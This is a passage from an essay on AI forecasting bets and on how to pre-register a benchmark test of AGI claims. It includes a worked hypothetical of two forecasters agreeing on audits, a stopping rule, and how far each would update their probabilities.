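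The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could cause a bigger dispute. One task in the bet is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. Marcus stresses Alpöge's guidance, and he wrote in November that, as far as he had heard, no new techniques had yet come out of the proof. He didn't mention the bet, but a judge who agreed with him would not count the proof. Brundage could reply with Alpöge's own account of how much Claude contributed.

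Litt settled a bet of his own without such an argument. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that in March 2025 he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that AI would not be able to write by itself, by 2030, a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. Litt would judge the quality himself. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results. No AI had yet written such a paper, but he expected one very soon.

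Litt also explained which of his assumptions had failed. He had thought that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and that models would need certain skills they lacked, but their enormous knowledge made up for some of those skills. He could have used the models' narrowness as an excuse, but the bet was only about the papers, however a model wrote them.

Wording can also cause trouble for forecasters who judge their own predictions. Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By August she had decided the prediction was wrong, but she then found the matter "more ambiguous" than she had assumed (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

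Even a clear bet may test the wrong thing. Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett had earlier taken the long-timeline side of a bet, at even odds, that at most one of several milestones would be reached before 2026. One was a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records that Barnett later expected to lose, partly because his timelines had been too long and partly because he had chosen the milestones badly.

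### An invented registration

A realistic registration has to account for hidden tasks and different harnesses. *Import AI 469* (Clark, 2026) describes a benchmark of games in seven tiers of difficulty. The benchmark's makers have released 21 games and withheld the rest. Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 beat some of the tier-six tasks when they had a harness, so a registered forecast would have to specify the harness too.

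Suppose Ruth and Omar register their views on an upcoming benchmark called Openbrief. It has 200 projects with no precise goal, each of which would take a skilled person about a week. The makers publish 40 for practice and hide the other 160. Experts compare a model's work with a skilled person's without knowing which is which. The model passes if it produces work they rate at least as good on half of the hidden projects, for no more than $2,000 per project.

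As before, Ruth gives a probability of 0.9 to her core claim that current methods will not reach AGI within ten years, and Omar gives 0.7 to his core claim that they will. They register three conditions for a fair test.

| Condition | Ruth | Omar | Agreed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden projects did not leak | 0.9 | 0.9 | An outside auditor searches the training data for them and for close copies |
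| The projects require judgment | 0.6 | 0.8 | A separate team tries to write a program that marks the work. The condition fails if the program agrees with the experts more than 80% of the time |
| The set-up brings out what the model can do | 0.8 | 0.5 | Engineers follow the stopping rule below |

If the conditions are independent, Ruth puts the chance that all three hold at 43%, and Omar puts it at 36%. They agree that if all three hold, a pass has a 5% chance if Ruth's core claim is true and a 50% chance if Omar's is. If any condition fails, they put the chance of a pass at 50% either way, so the result is no evidence for either claim. Let *s* be the probability that all three conditions hold. A pass then multiplies the odds on Ruth's claim by 1 − 0.9*s*, and a failure multiplies them by 1 + 0.9*s*. After a favourable audit of a condition, both raise its probability to 0.95.

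| Result | Ruth's probability for her claim | Omar's probability for Ruth's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Pass, no audits | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Pass, three favourable audits | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Failure, no audits | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Failure, three favourable audits | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Ruth and Omar would still disagree in every row, but each has said in advance how far they would move. They also agree to ignore the score, whichever of them it favours, if an audit shows that a condition failed.

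The stopping rule limits how long Omar can blame the set-up. Teams of engineers improve the set-up on the 40 practice projects until three teams in a row have failed to raise the score by more than two points, or until eight weeks have passed. They then freeze it and run it on the hidden projects. Failures by weak teams are poor evidence that an ability is missing, so Ruth and Omar should choose the teams together. The rule ends the elicitation regress at a point they both accepted before they knew the score, but it can't prove that no better set-up exists.

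They also agree that either of them may propose a new auxiliary after the result, but only with a way to test it. Until somebody runs that test, the registered change in probability stands.

### Where registration falls short

An audit is impossible if the developer keeps the evidence private. When OpenAI released its large set of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had not disclosed its procedure or the system's architecture and failure rate. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the system wrote each proof in one attempt or revised it repeatedly using Lean. He concluded that the system could be either a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with no generality.

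The developer of a model that takes Openbrief could likewise refuse to let anyone search its training data. Ruth and Omar could agree that a condition nobody can audit keeps its original probability. Under this rule, if the other two audits were favourable, a pass would lower Ruth's probability to 0.71 instead of 0.67. This gives the developer only a weak reason to cooperate, because Ruth already thought a leak was unlikely.

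Developers can also learn from a published registration which test people will be watching, and they may train their models for it. Hiding the 160 projects helps only partly, since developers can still see from the 40 practice projects what to prepare for. Ruth and Omar could register several tests of the same ability and pick one at random after the model's training ends, but somebody would have to pay for all of them.

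The hardest problem is that nobody can list every auxiliary in advance. An astronomer registering the assumptions behind the predicted path of Uranus could easily have forgotten to state that there was no other planet. Le Verrier's late addition of one was still reasonable, because he told astronomers where to look. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 also came late, and a registration that mentioned only tools and budgets would have missed the discarded reasoning. A ban on late auxiliaries would have excluded both explanations, whereas Ruth and Omar's rule would have admitted them once somebody had found the planet or rerun the model. But some late auxiliaries are true and very expensive to test, so under this rule a wrong registered change in probability could stand for years.
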